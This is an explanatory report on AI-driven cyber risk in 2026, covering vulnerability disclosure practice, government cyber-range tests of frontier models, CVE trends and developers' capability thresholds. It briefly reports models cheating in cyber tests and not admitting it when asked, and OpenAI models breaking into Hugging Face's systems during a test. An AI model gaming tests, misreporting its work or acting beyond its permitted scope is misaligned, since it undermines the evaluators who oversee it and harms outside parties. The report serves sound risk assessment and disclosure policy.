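# AI-driven cyber risk in 2026 and how developers disclose dangerous capabilities to governments and software makers

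## Vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities, and who is told about them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the software do something it should not. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting such flaws, usually first to the people who can repair them and later to everyone else. Human researchers developed the practice over several decades, for flaws that turned up one at a time. AI models, here meaning the large language models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train to read and write text and code, can now find flaws too, and in 2026 they became able to find and exploit them faster than people could repair them. The models' developers report individual flaws to whoever maintains the software. They also warn governments, software makers and the public about what a model can do, using much of the vocabulary that was developed for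 reporting flaws.

### The life of one flaw

Heron is a hypothetical web browser whose maker publishes the source code and lets other companies build their own browsers on it. When a page plays a video, Heron reserves a block of memory to keep track of it, then releases the block for other uses when the video closes. In one rare sequence of events, another part of the program keeps using the old address, a bug known as a use-after-free. A hostile web page can deliberately trigger this sequence and fill the released block with the attacker's data, which Heron then treats as its own records. A skilled enough attacker can use this to make the browser run their instructions.

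A software flaw may go undiscovered for years. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2001) observed in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that such a flaw poses little danger, since nobody knows to use it. The danger starts to rise when somebody finds it.

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States, calls a security researcher who finds a flaw the finder. She becomes the reporter when she notifies the vendor, the company that makes the product. Many open-source projects have no company behind them, only maintainers who look after the code. Before she notifies the vendor, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists because the vendor does not know of it. Working code that uses the flaw is called an exploit. One exploit is often not enough against a modern browser, which runs web pages inside a restricted compartment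 called a sandbox. An attacker then needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox, and the whole sequence is called an exploit chain.

She privately sends Heron's maker a list of the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the fault, and a small program that demonstrates it, called a proof of concept. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details later, by agreement or at a deadline. If the company never answered, she could turn to an external coordinator, often a national agency, which passes reports between finders and vendors. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

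Heron's engineers reproduce the fault, prioritize it against their other work, and write a patch. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet by agreement, which is called an embargo. Real browser makers work the same way. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, aims to make security bug reports public once the fix has reached most users, within about 14 weeks, according to its *Chrome Security FAQ*. Under an older version of Chromium's rules, only the security team and the engineers working on the fix could see reports of serious bugs.

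An embargo can fail because someone leaks the flaw or because someone else, possibly an attacker, finds it independently, which is called rediscovery. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and the embargo lasts longer. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, says it cannot know for sure when an attacker already had a bug the team reported, but it has seen this happen often enough to build its policy around it.

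The flaw needs a standard identifier before publication. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign these identifiers and publish a matching CVE record for each vulnerability, ideally when it is first publicly disclosed. The record holds the CVE Program's descriptive data about the flaw and lets a hospital's technician and a browser engineer be confident they are discussing the same bug.

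Once a patch ships, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. Users remain exposed until they install the fix, and the time between its release and its installation is called the patch gap. With open code like Chrome's, attackers can even read a fix before it ships. Computer Weekly reported that updates every two weeks helped cut Chrome's average gap from 35 days to 15, and that Google then moved to weekly security updates.

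The companies that build on Heron's code add a further delay, because each must incorporate the patch before it can ship the fix to its users. In July 2025, Tim Willis of Project Zero called this delay the "upstream patch gap". He argued that, for users, a flaw is fixed only when the update is on their device.

After some weeks the researcher publishes her technical account. According to CERT/CC, the people in such a case repeatedly ask what they should do in response to what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. Disclosure is over when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody", as they eventually are for Heron's flaw.

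### A warning with no patch at the end

Suppose an AI company tests an unreleased model on Heron. The model finds the same flaw in an afternoon, writes an exploit for it, and does the same for a few hundred other programs. The company can report each flaw, but none of those reports would convey the most alarming fact, that a machine can now do this cheaply. Telling others what a model can do, rather than reporting a single flaw it found, is called capability disclosure. With this kind of disclosure, there is no clear point at which to stop asking CERT/CC's two questions.

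A dangerous capability has no maintainer who can patch it like a software flaw. The company that built the model can withhold it, restrict who uses it or train it to refuse, but those measures affect only that company's model. Another developer with similar computers and methods may build the same ability soon afterwards, and as training gets cheaper, smaller groups can follow. Disclosing the capability therefore gives governments and software makers time to prepare. That time is most useful while attackers either do not know the ability exists or cannot get access to a model that has it, and both conditions are temporary.

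Defenders can use that time to look for flaws to repair, which takes the same skill as looking for flaws to attack. A developer can let them use the model early, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reported that the project's partners may share their findings with regulators, maintainers and the public.

Some developers compared the disclosure of AI risks to CVD early on. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, a response to the UK government, proposed that developers disclose to each other "any significant risks and corresponding mitigations", and named CVD as the precedent. The comparison works well for techniques that make a model ignore its safeguards, since one company's countermeasure may work for another. It works less well for a model's underlying capabilities, because if a model is good at breaking into browsers, the developer has no corresponding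 mitigation to share along with the warning.

### Four audiences

Vendors and maintainers can respond to a vulnerability report by fixing the flaw it describes. A capability warning identifies no specific flaw, but they can still prepare by clearing their backlog of old bugs, getting patches to users faster, adding people to review incoming reports, and running the model over their own code if the developer lets them. This work takes weeks or months, so they gain more from an early warning than from a detailed one, though a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings may not manage any of it.

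When a developer reports a dangerous capability, governments can check the claim with their own testers, alert the operators of power grids and hospitals, inform allies, and press the developer to guard the model against theft. It is less certain how much information they will receive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company would "aim to share" information with the authorities, which "may include" the model's relevant characteristics, the test results and the plans for mitigation. The paper scores the passage at 50% because of that wording. Companies have reasons to be vague, including the fear that trade secrets will leak from government computers.

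Warning other developers is awkward because they may be about to create the same danger. A warning lets them test their own models for the capability, hold back a release or tighten security, but it could also make them hurry because a rival has got there first. Several companies nevertheless accepted the principle of disclosure early. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists voluntary commitments to the US government to report systems' capabilities and limitations. It also describes commitments by some developers to share information with other companies and to give the UK government early or priority access to models for safety research.

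Another audience is the public, including every business and household that has to install the update. People can patch promptly, retire devices that no longer get fixes, and demand better from vendors and legislators. In a 2007 essay, Schneier argued for telling them because secrecy keeps people from judging their own risk. But anything disclosed to the public also reaches attackers.

How much to tell each audience depends on what the detail would be worth to an attacker.

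| Detail | Who has a use for it | What an attacker gains if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| An unfixed flaw exists in a named product | Companies that build on the product | A place to look |
| Technical description and proof of concept | The vendor's engineers | The discovery itself, and a start on the exploit |
| A complete exploit chain | The few people who test the fix | A ready weapon until users update |
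| A model can find and exploit flaws | All four audiences | Proof that the method works, and a reason to seek access |
| The prompts and tools that brought the ability out | Government testers, safety staff at other developers | A recipe to try on any comparable model |
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system | The developer | The ability itself, without the developer's safeguards |

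The top rows are disputed. CERT/CC cautions that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give adversaries the advantage. Project Zero argues that the risk depends on how much detail is released. It says that merely announcing a reported bug in a given component doesn't materially help an attacker, and that even its own proof-of-concept code almost always needs substantial further work before it can be used in an attack. Both points assume that the further work is slow and needs rare skill, so they weaken if a model can search a named component or finish a partial exploit with little effort.

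A finder can also prove that a finding exists while revealing almost nothing about it. Before notifying a project's maintainers, Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can practicably reconstruct the report from the hash. Once the disclosure window closes and Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not altered the text since publishing the hash.

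### From secrecy to deadlines

People argued over how much to publish about software flaws long before AI models could find them. In the early years of networks, people who found a flaw reported it privately to the vendor and waited. CERT became a clearing house for these reports after 1988, but it published only once a fix existed, so vendors, in Schneier's account, had no reason to hurry. Some threatened the researchers instead. Flaws went unfixed for years, and impatient researchers began to publish everything on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure.

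Vendors hated the practice. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that had followed published demonstrations. Schneier answered with what he called the window of exposure, which treats the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an easy-to-use attack tool, and falls after the patch, though never to zero. The aim is to minimise the area under the curve. Secrecy is meant to keep the danger low, while publication is meant to shorten the period of danger by embarrassing the vendor into action. Which approach works better depends on how often attackers already know of the flaw and how fast vendors act without public pressure. Schneier thought that experience since the early 1990s favoured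 publication, but he offered no measurements. He too wanted vendors to have a few weeks' notice and researchers to refrain from releasing easy-to-use attack tools.

Others also took that middle position. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* recounts that a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy in 2000 setting out what finders and vendors owe each other. By 2001, CERT gave vendors 45 days before it published a flaw. Schneier argued in 2007 that users suffer most of the harm from a vulnerability, so vendors see it mainly as a public-relations problem. Giving vendors private notice first therefore works only as long as they face the threat of publication.

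Google's Project Zero, which began in 2014, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and published the details if no fix had appeared by then. Its researchers had previously let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. (Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that older model, while CERT/CC uses the term more broadly.) By July 2025 Project Zero had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them before users had a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and it admits that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from slower handling of reports by lesser-known researchers.

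The team kept adjusting the rule. Until 2019 it could publish as soon as a fix appeared. From January 2020 it waited the full 90 days by default, even if the fix came early, which gave users more time to install it (Willis, 2020). In 2021 the team switched to a "90+30" rule, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and, if they met the deadline, delayed the technical details by 30 more days (Willis, 2021). The deadline for flaws already under attack was seven days. Time limits had meanwhile spread well beyond Google. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, credits CERT/CC, Facebook, Google and Rain Forest Puppy among its models and urges all researchers to adopt some time limit.

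In 2025, AI developers had to decide how to disclose flaws found by AI. Google applied the same rules it uses for human researchers to Big Sleep, an AI bug-finding project that Google DeepMind runs with Project Zero. Big Sleep also joined a trial, which Willis explained that July, in which the team announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The announcement names the product and the deadline but gives no technical details.

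OpenAI had taken the opposite approach a month earlier. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it said that its systems had already found zero-days in other people's software, and it left its disclosure timelines open-ended by default. It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that maintainers would need longer to fix properly. Under OpenAI's September *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every report of a machine-found flaw before OpenAI sends it, and publication usually waits for the vendor's consent. If the vendor does not respond or attackers are already using the flaw, OpenAI may publish without consent or report the flaw to bodies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

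OpenAI's approach is easier on an overworked maintainer than a deadline that starts with every report. But it has no fixed date, which Project Zero credits with making vendors work faster, only a threat of disclosure that OpenAI may or may not carry out. Anthropic first adopted the 90-day deadline, then announced shorter ones in 2026 in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

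## Evidence that AI-driven cyber risk rose in 2026

Cyber risk rises when attackers gain new abilities, when more of them use those abilities, or when their targets stay exposed for longer. No single source measures all of this. Government testers measure what models can do against practice targets, databases list published software flaws, and security companies and AI developers watch for real attacks. The test results rose steeply in 2026 and are well documented. There is much less evidence of actual harm, and most of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the tests without it.

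### Tests on practice targets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of self-contained hacking exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI rates each exercise by how long a human expert would need to complete it. More than a third of these times come from timed attempts by experts, and the rest are expert estimates. AISI uses a model's success rates across the suite to calculate its 80% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The 80% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, was 16 minutes.

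In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a steeper trend.

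By then the suite was almost too easy to measure them. Only six of its tasks were eight hours or longer, the longest was 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. An attacker with more money could exceed that limit, so the figures are too low in that respect. They are also based on few models and, for the long tasks, very few human timings. When AISI left out each model in turn to check how much any one affected the result, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

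Other groups get similar numbers. AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive hacking, with the help of ten security professionals, and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The estimates share a method, so they could also share its faults.

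Test scores may overstate a model's ability because models can cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat in some cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking a machine that was not the target. AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and they know of no score that undetected cheating has inflated. They cannot rule it out, because the models did not reliably disclose cheating when asked.

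Short exercises also leave out the hardest part of a real attack, stringing together dozens of steps across many machines. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold and needs 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

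A month later, AISI had results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Anthropic had trained the existing model further rather than launching a new one, so a warning about what a model can do may be out of date within weeks.

The Last Ones had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. AISI therefore spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research. The range has separate zones for office work, administration and research, protects its internal traffic, and runs automated security software. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI did not build in a route to the target and predicted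 that no model released in 2026 would reach it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models took control of the research zone in Zero Energy, the institute's hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours, but its median was 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429.

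Several test conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and turned off one of Windows' main protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was there to respond. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had meant the models to break in from outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal services from the start, though without login credentials. Zero Energy therefore measured what a model can do once it is inside a well-built network that nobody is watching. Even so, the models had to find their own way, which The Last Ones did not require.

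*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If evasion lags behind the other skills, tests without defenders will overstate what a model could do in a monitored network.

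### The flood of published flaws

AI models that are good at finding software flaws should increase the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and in 2026 that number grew at a record rate. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities and their exploitation, had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In February, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had forecast about 59,000 for 2026, though the top of its range was near 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026).

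Much of the growth came late in the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had 57,883 records after eight months. CVE.ICU's November figure, from less than eleven weeks later, was roughly 40,000 higher, which implies that records were added at about twice the earlier monthly pace. The two trackers may count slightly differently, but a difference of a few per cent would not change this conclusion.

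None of this directly measures danger. A new CVE record may describe an old flaw. If a model finds the use-after-free in Heron, the hypothetical browser, and the maker fixes it, the CVE count rises by one and Heron's users are safer. If defenders search much harder one year, there could be far more records and less danger.

Zero Day Clock warns that published records grew partly because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, so some of the increase may not reflect more flaws being found. But the increase also appears in a single company's updates. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July, its largest monthly update up to then, and more than a thousand in November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026).

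Josh Bressers, who runs coordinated disclosure at VulnCheck, attributes most of the growth in vulnerability records to people searching with AI. This is an informed judgement rather than a count. His colleague Patrick Garrity listed 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery for the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. At the pace of publication at the time, that would be only 2 or 3% of the records. Anthropic's share was smaller still, with 442 records by 9 November. Finders do not have to name their tools, so the true proportion is probably much higher than the documented one, but nobody has measured it.

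Searching for more flaws can also add risk, because publishing them informs attackers. In November more than 100 CVE records appeared for OpenEMR, a free medical records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck, which had issued many of the records, put decoy copies of the program online to observe attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses. The published records increased the danger to clinics that had not yet updated, regardless of whether a person or an AI had found the flaws.

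AI has mostly added noise to public exploit code, which makes the amount published an unreliable indicator of risk, even though an exploit is closer to an attack than a flaw is. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published demonstrations and write-ups by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. But Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the team most often rejects entries on the code-sharing site GitHub because they contain no exploit code. AI-written fakes now routinely appear after a prominent flaw is announced.

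### Attacks in which AI took part

Evidence that an attacker used AI depends on someone having observed it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, and sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work.

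Anthropic could give this much detail because the attackers used its own service, which let its staff examine the attackers' requests and what the model did. The account is close to the most direct evidence of AI use possible, but it comes from one company describing its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check the estimate of how much of the work the model did.

In late 2026, some news outlets reported AI-assisted attacks without giving their grounds for saying that AI was involved. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions such attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget describes an "AI-powered hack" that put some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days. The attacks may well have happened as described, but they are weak evidence about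 AI until an investigator, a victim or a model's developer explains how they know it was used.

An attack's speed is unreliable evidence that the attackers used AI. The OpenEMR attackers moved within a day, but a simple script can scan the internet for a newly published flaw, and attackers were quick before 2026 too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited nearly 29% of the flaws VulnCheck newly identified as exploited in 2025 by the day their CVE records appeared.

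### How long a warning stays useful

The strongest models in AISI's tests are closed, so people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. Anybody can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it in private, and after release its developer can no longer monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. A warning about a closed model's capabilities therefore gives time to prepare only until an open-weight model has the same capabilities.

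In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open models take to match the cyber capabilities of closed ones. AISI ran its usual tests on each open model, found an earlier closed model with about the same results, and measured the time between their release dates. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short exercises and did worse on the ranges. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

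Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out too late for that comparison. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

| Model | Weights | Released or announced | Average steps of 32 | Full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
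| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 matched a closed model from five months earlier on average steps completed, and was only a little over three months behind Mythos Preview on first full completion. The gap was much wider on a third test, in which the testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web page code and asked for working exploits. The best closed models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The lag therefore depends on the measure, and an open model may be able to take over a weakly defended network well before it can write a browser exploit.

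The useful time after a warning is the notice the developer gives before release, plus the lag until a comparable open model appears, minus the time it takes to act. With one month's notice and a lag of 4 to 7 months, a software maker has 5 to 8 months. If finding and fixing the flaws and distributing the repair takes three of those, users have 2 to 5 months to install it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so the same lag would have put a comparable open model between early August and early November. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, it would be between January and April 2027.

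These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The closed models in AISI's comparison date from February 2026 or earlier, and the institute cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that came in April. The window could be longer than 7 months for abilities of that kind. It could also be far shorter, because the calculation assumes attackers must wait for an open model, when someone who steals a closed model's weights or gets past its safeguards has the ability at once.

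A lag also matters less when progress is fast. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the leader's, which may be enough against a poorly protected target. An attacker with a weaker model can also afford to fail many times. AISI put the price of one full-length attempt on a range at about $85 for the Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

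### The case for doubt

Sceptics can point to the lack of measured harm, for which VulnCheck has the best figures. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on Garrity's list, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become CVE records and attackers had exploited one. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, a number that held steady even though far more flaws were available. Garrity concluded that, for now, frontier models were more likely to help defenders than attackers.

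The 1.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flaw gets onto such a list when somebody finds it with AI and reports it, as defenders do. Attackers who find flaws with AI keep quiet, and if an attack is discovered, the record probably won't show how the attacker found the flaw. But if many attackers were using AI this way, more flaws should be attacked before they are published. Instead, the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% in 2025 to about 23% in the first half of 2026. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on this point, at least up to June.

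Exploitation of software flaws appears to have increased after June. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first six months of 2026, and Clubic reports that VulnCheck's total for the year had reached 1,363 by mid-November, compared with 884 in all of 2025. If the two 2026 figures count the same thing, the monthly average rose from about 80 in the first half of the year to about 190 after June. VulnCheck says the share of flaws that are exploited has remained stable at about 1.4%, but at a stable share, doubling the total number of flaws also doubles the number that defenders must deal with urgently. Part of the increase may come from better detection. For example, VulnCheck's decoys detected attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The totals also do not show whether the attackers used AI.

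Another objection is that models have succeeded only on networks that nobody was defending. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design of Zero Energy, accepts this. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a large bank that monitors its systems around the clock than to a small clinic with an old server and no security staff.

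Some of those who publish these figures would profit from alarm. VulnCheck sells data that a worried company would want to buy, and an AI developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful. This is a good reason to prefer figures from bodies with nothing to sell. AISI is one such body, and it reported the steepest increases of 2026, although it depends on developers to let it test models with the safeguards off. Companies that would profit from alarm do not always publish alarming figures, since Garrity's reassuring ones come from VulnCheck.

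The shortage of observed cases will also become harder to interpret. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines leaves no record with any developer, unlike the 2025 espionage group. If attackers move to open models, fewer reports from developers could mean less misuse or just less visibility. Better tests can settle part of the dispute sooner. AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges and start models outside Zero Energy's network as well as inside it.

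## How a developer decides that a model is dangerous and announces it

A developer usually learns what a model can do before anyone outside the company, because its staff test the model during training. At that stage the company alone decides whether to call the model dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for this decision, based on capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which added safeguards apply. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber ability, while OpenAI has two and announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the higher one.

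### From test result to decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff begin with automated tests. For each test, they decide beforehand what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, at its strongest settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities because someone may later find a better way to use it.

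A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may have seen the answers in training or the exercises may be easier than real attacks. Staff can follow up with slower studies by experts or outside testers. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence instead of applying a fixed pass mark. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research.

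The group also reviews a report on safeguards, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent each one, and how much risk would remain. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

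The public statement comes last. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, what it found and why it decided to go ahead, redacting where it thinks necessary. A public warning about a model still in development goes beyond this promise, which covers releases.

### What counts as High and Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", meaning fairly well-protected systems, or the work of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Such a model would let attackers do much more of what they already do, so a gang that breaks into ten small companies a month might break into a thousand.

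OpenAI reserves Critical for unprecedented threats. A model qualifies if, given suitable tools, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. A Critical model told to take over computers that run Heron, the hypothetical browser, would find the flaws, build the exploit chain and escape the sandbox by itself, and it could do the same to many other well-protected products.

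The definitions contain no numbers, so much depends on how OpenAI interprets "many" and "hardened". Its own explanations have made the levels harder to tell apart. *Strengthening cyber resilience* described High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". That is close to the definition of Critical, which differs mainly in the number of systems and the absence of human help.

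Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI applied this rule to the High level after scores rose rapidly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new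 model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High.

That rating was a precaution. It showed which safeguards OpenAI had applied, but not that the model had demonstrably met the definition. OpenAI first took the same kind of precaution with Astra, then said that Astra had demonstrably met the definition.

### Anthropic's different approach

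Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) lists four capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The other two are the ability of a widely trusted AI system to carry out sabotage and the ability to automate research in fields such as AI. A model could become far better at hacking without reaching any of the four.

Anthropic can still act on cyber ability, as it did when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, but outsiders cannot check such a decision against a threshold set in advance. The policy's reporting rules require Risk Reports every three to six months, and an extra analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. A jump in hacking ability alone would not require the extra analysis, because the rule covers only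 risks from weapons, sabotage and automated research. Anthropic could still publish one voluntarily or describe the ability in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the new policy's fundamental design principle. This flexibility lets Anthropic restrict access to a model without first arguing over whether it has exploited "many" systems. But a later management could release a similar model without breaking any written rule on cyber ability.

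### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which gave no test scores. OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

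OpenAI was already tightening security because some of its other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites both events as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

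OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra but continued some training and testing under the new controls. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt development depends on whether those controls met the framework's Critical standard. OpenAI did not say that they did in either August post. In 2025, it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, it was still promising to "evolve" the framework.

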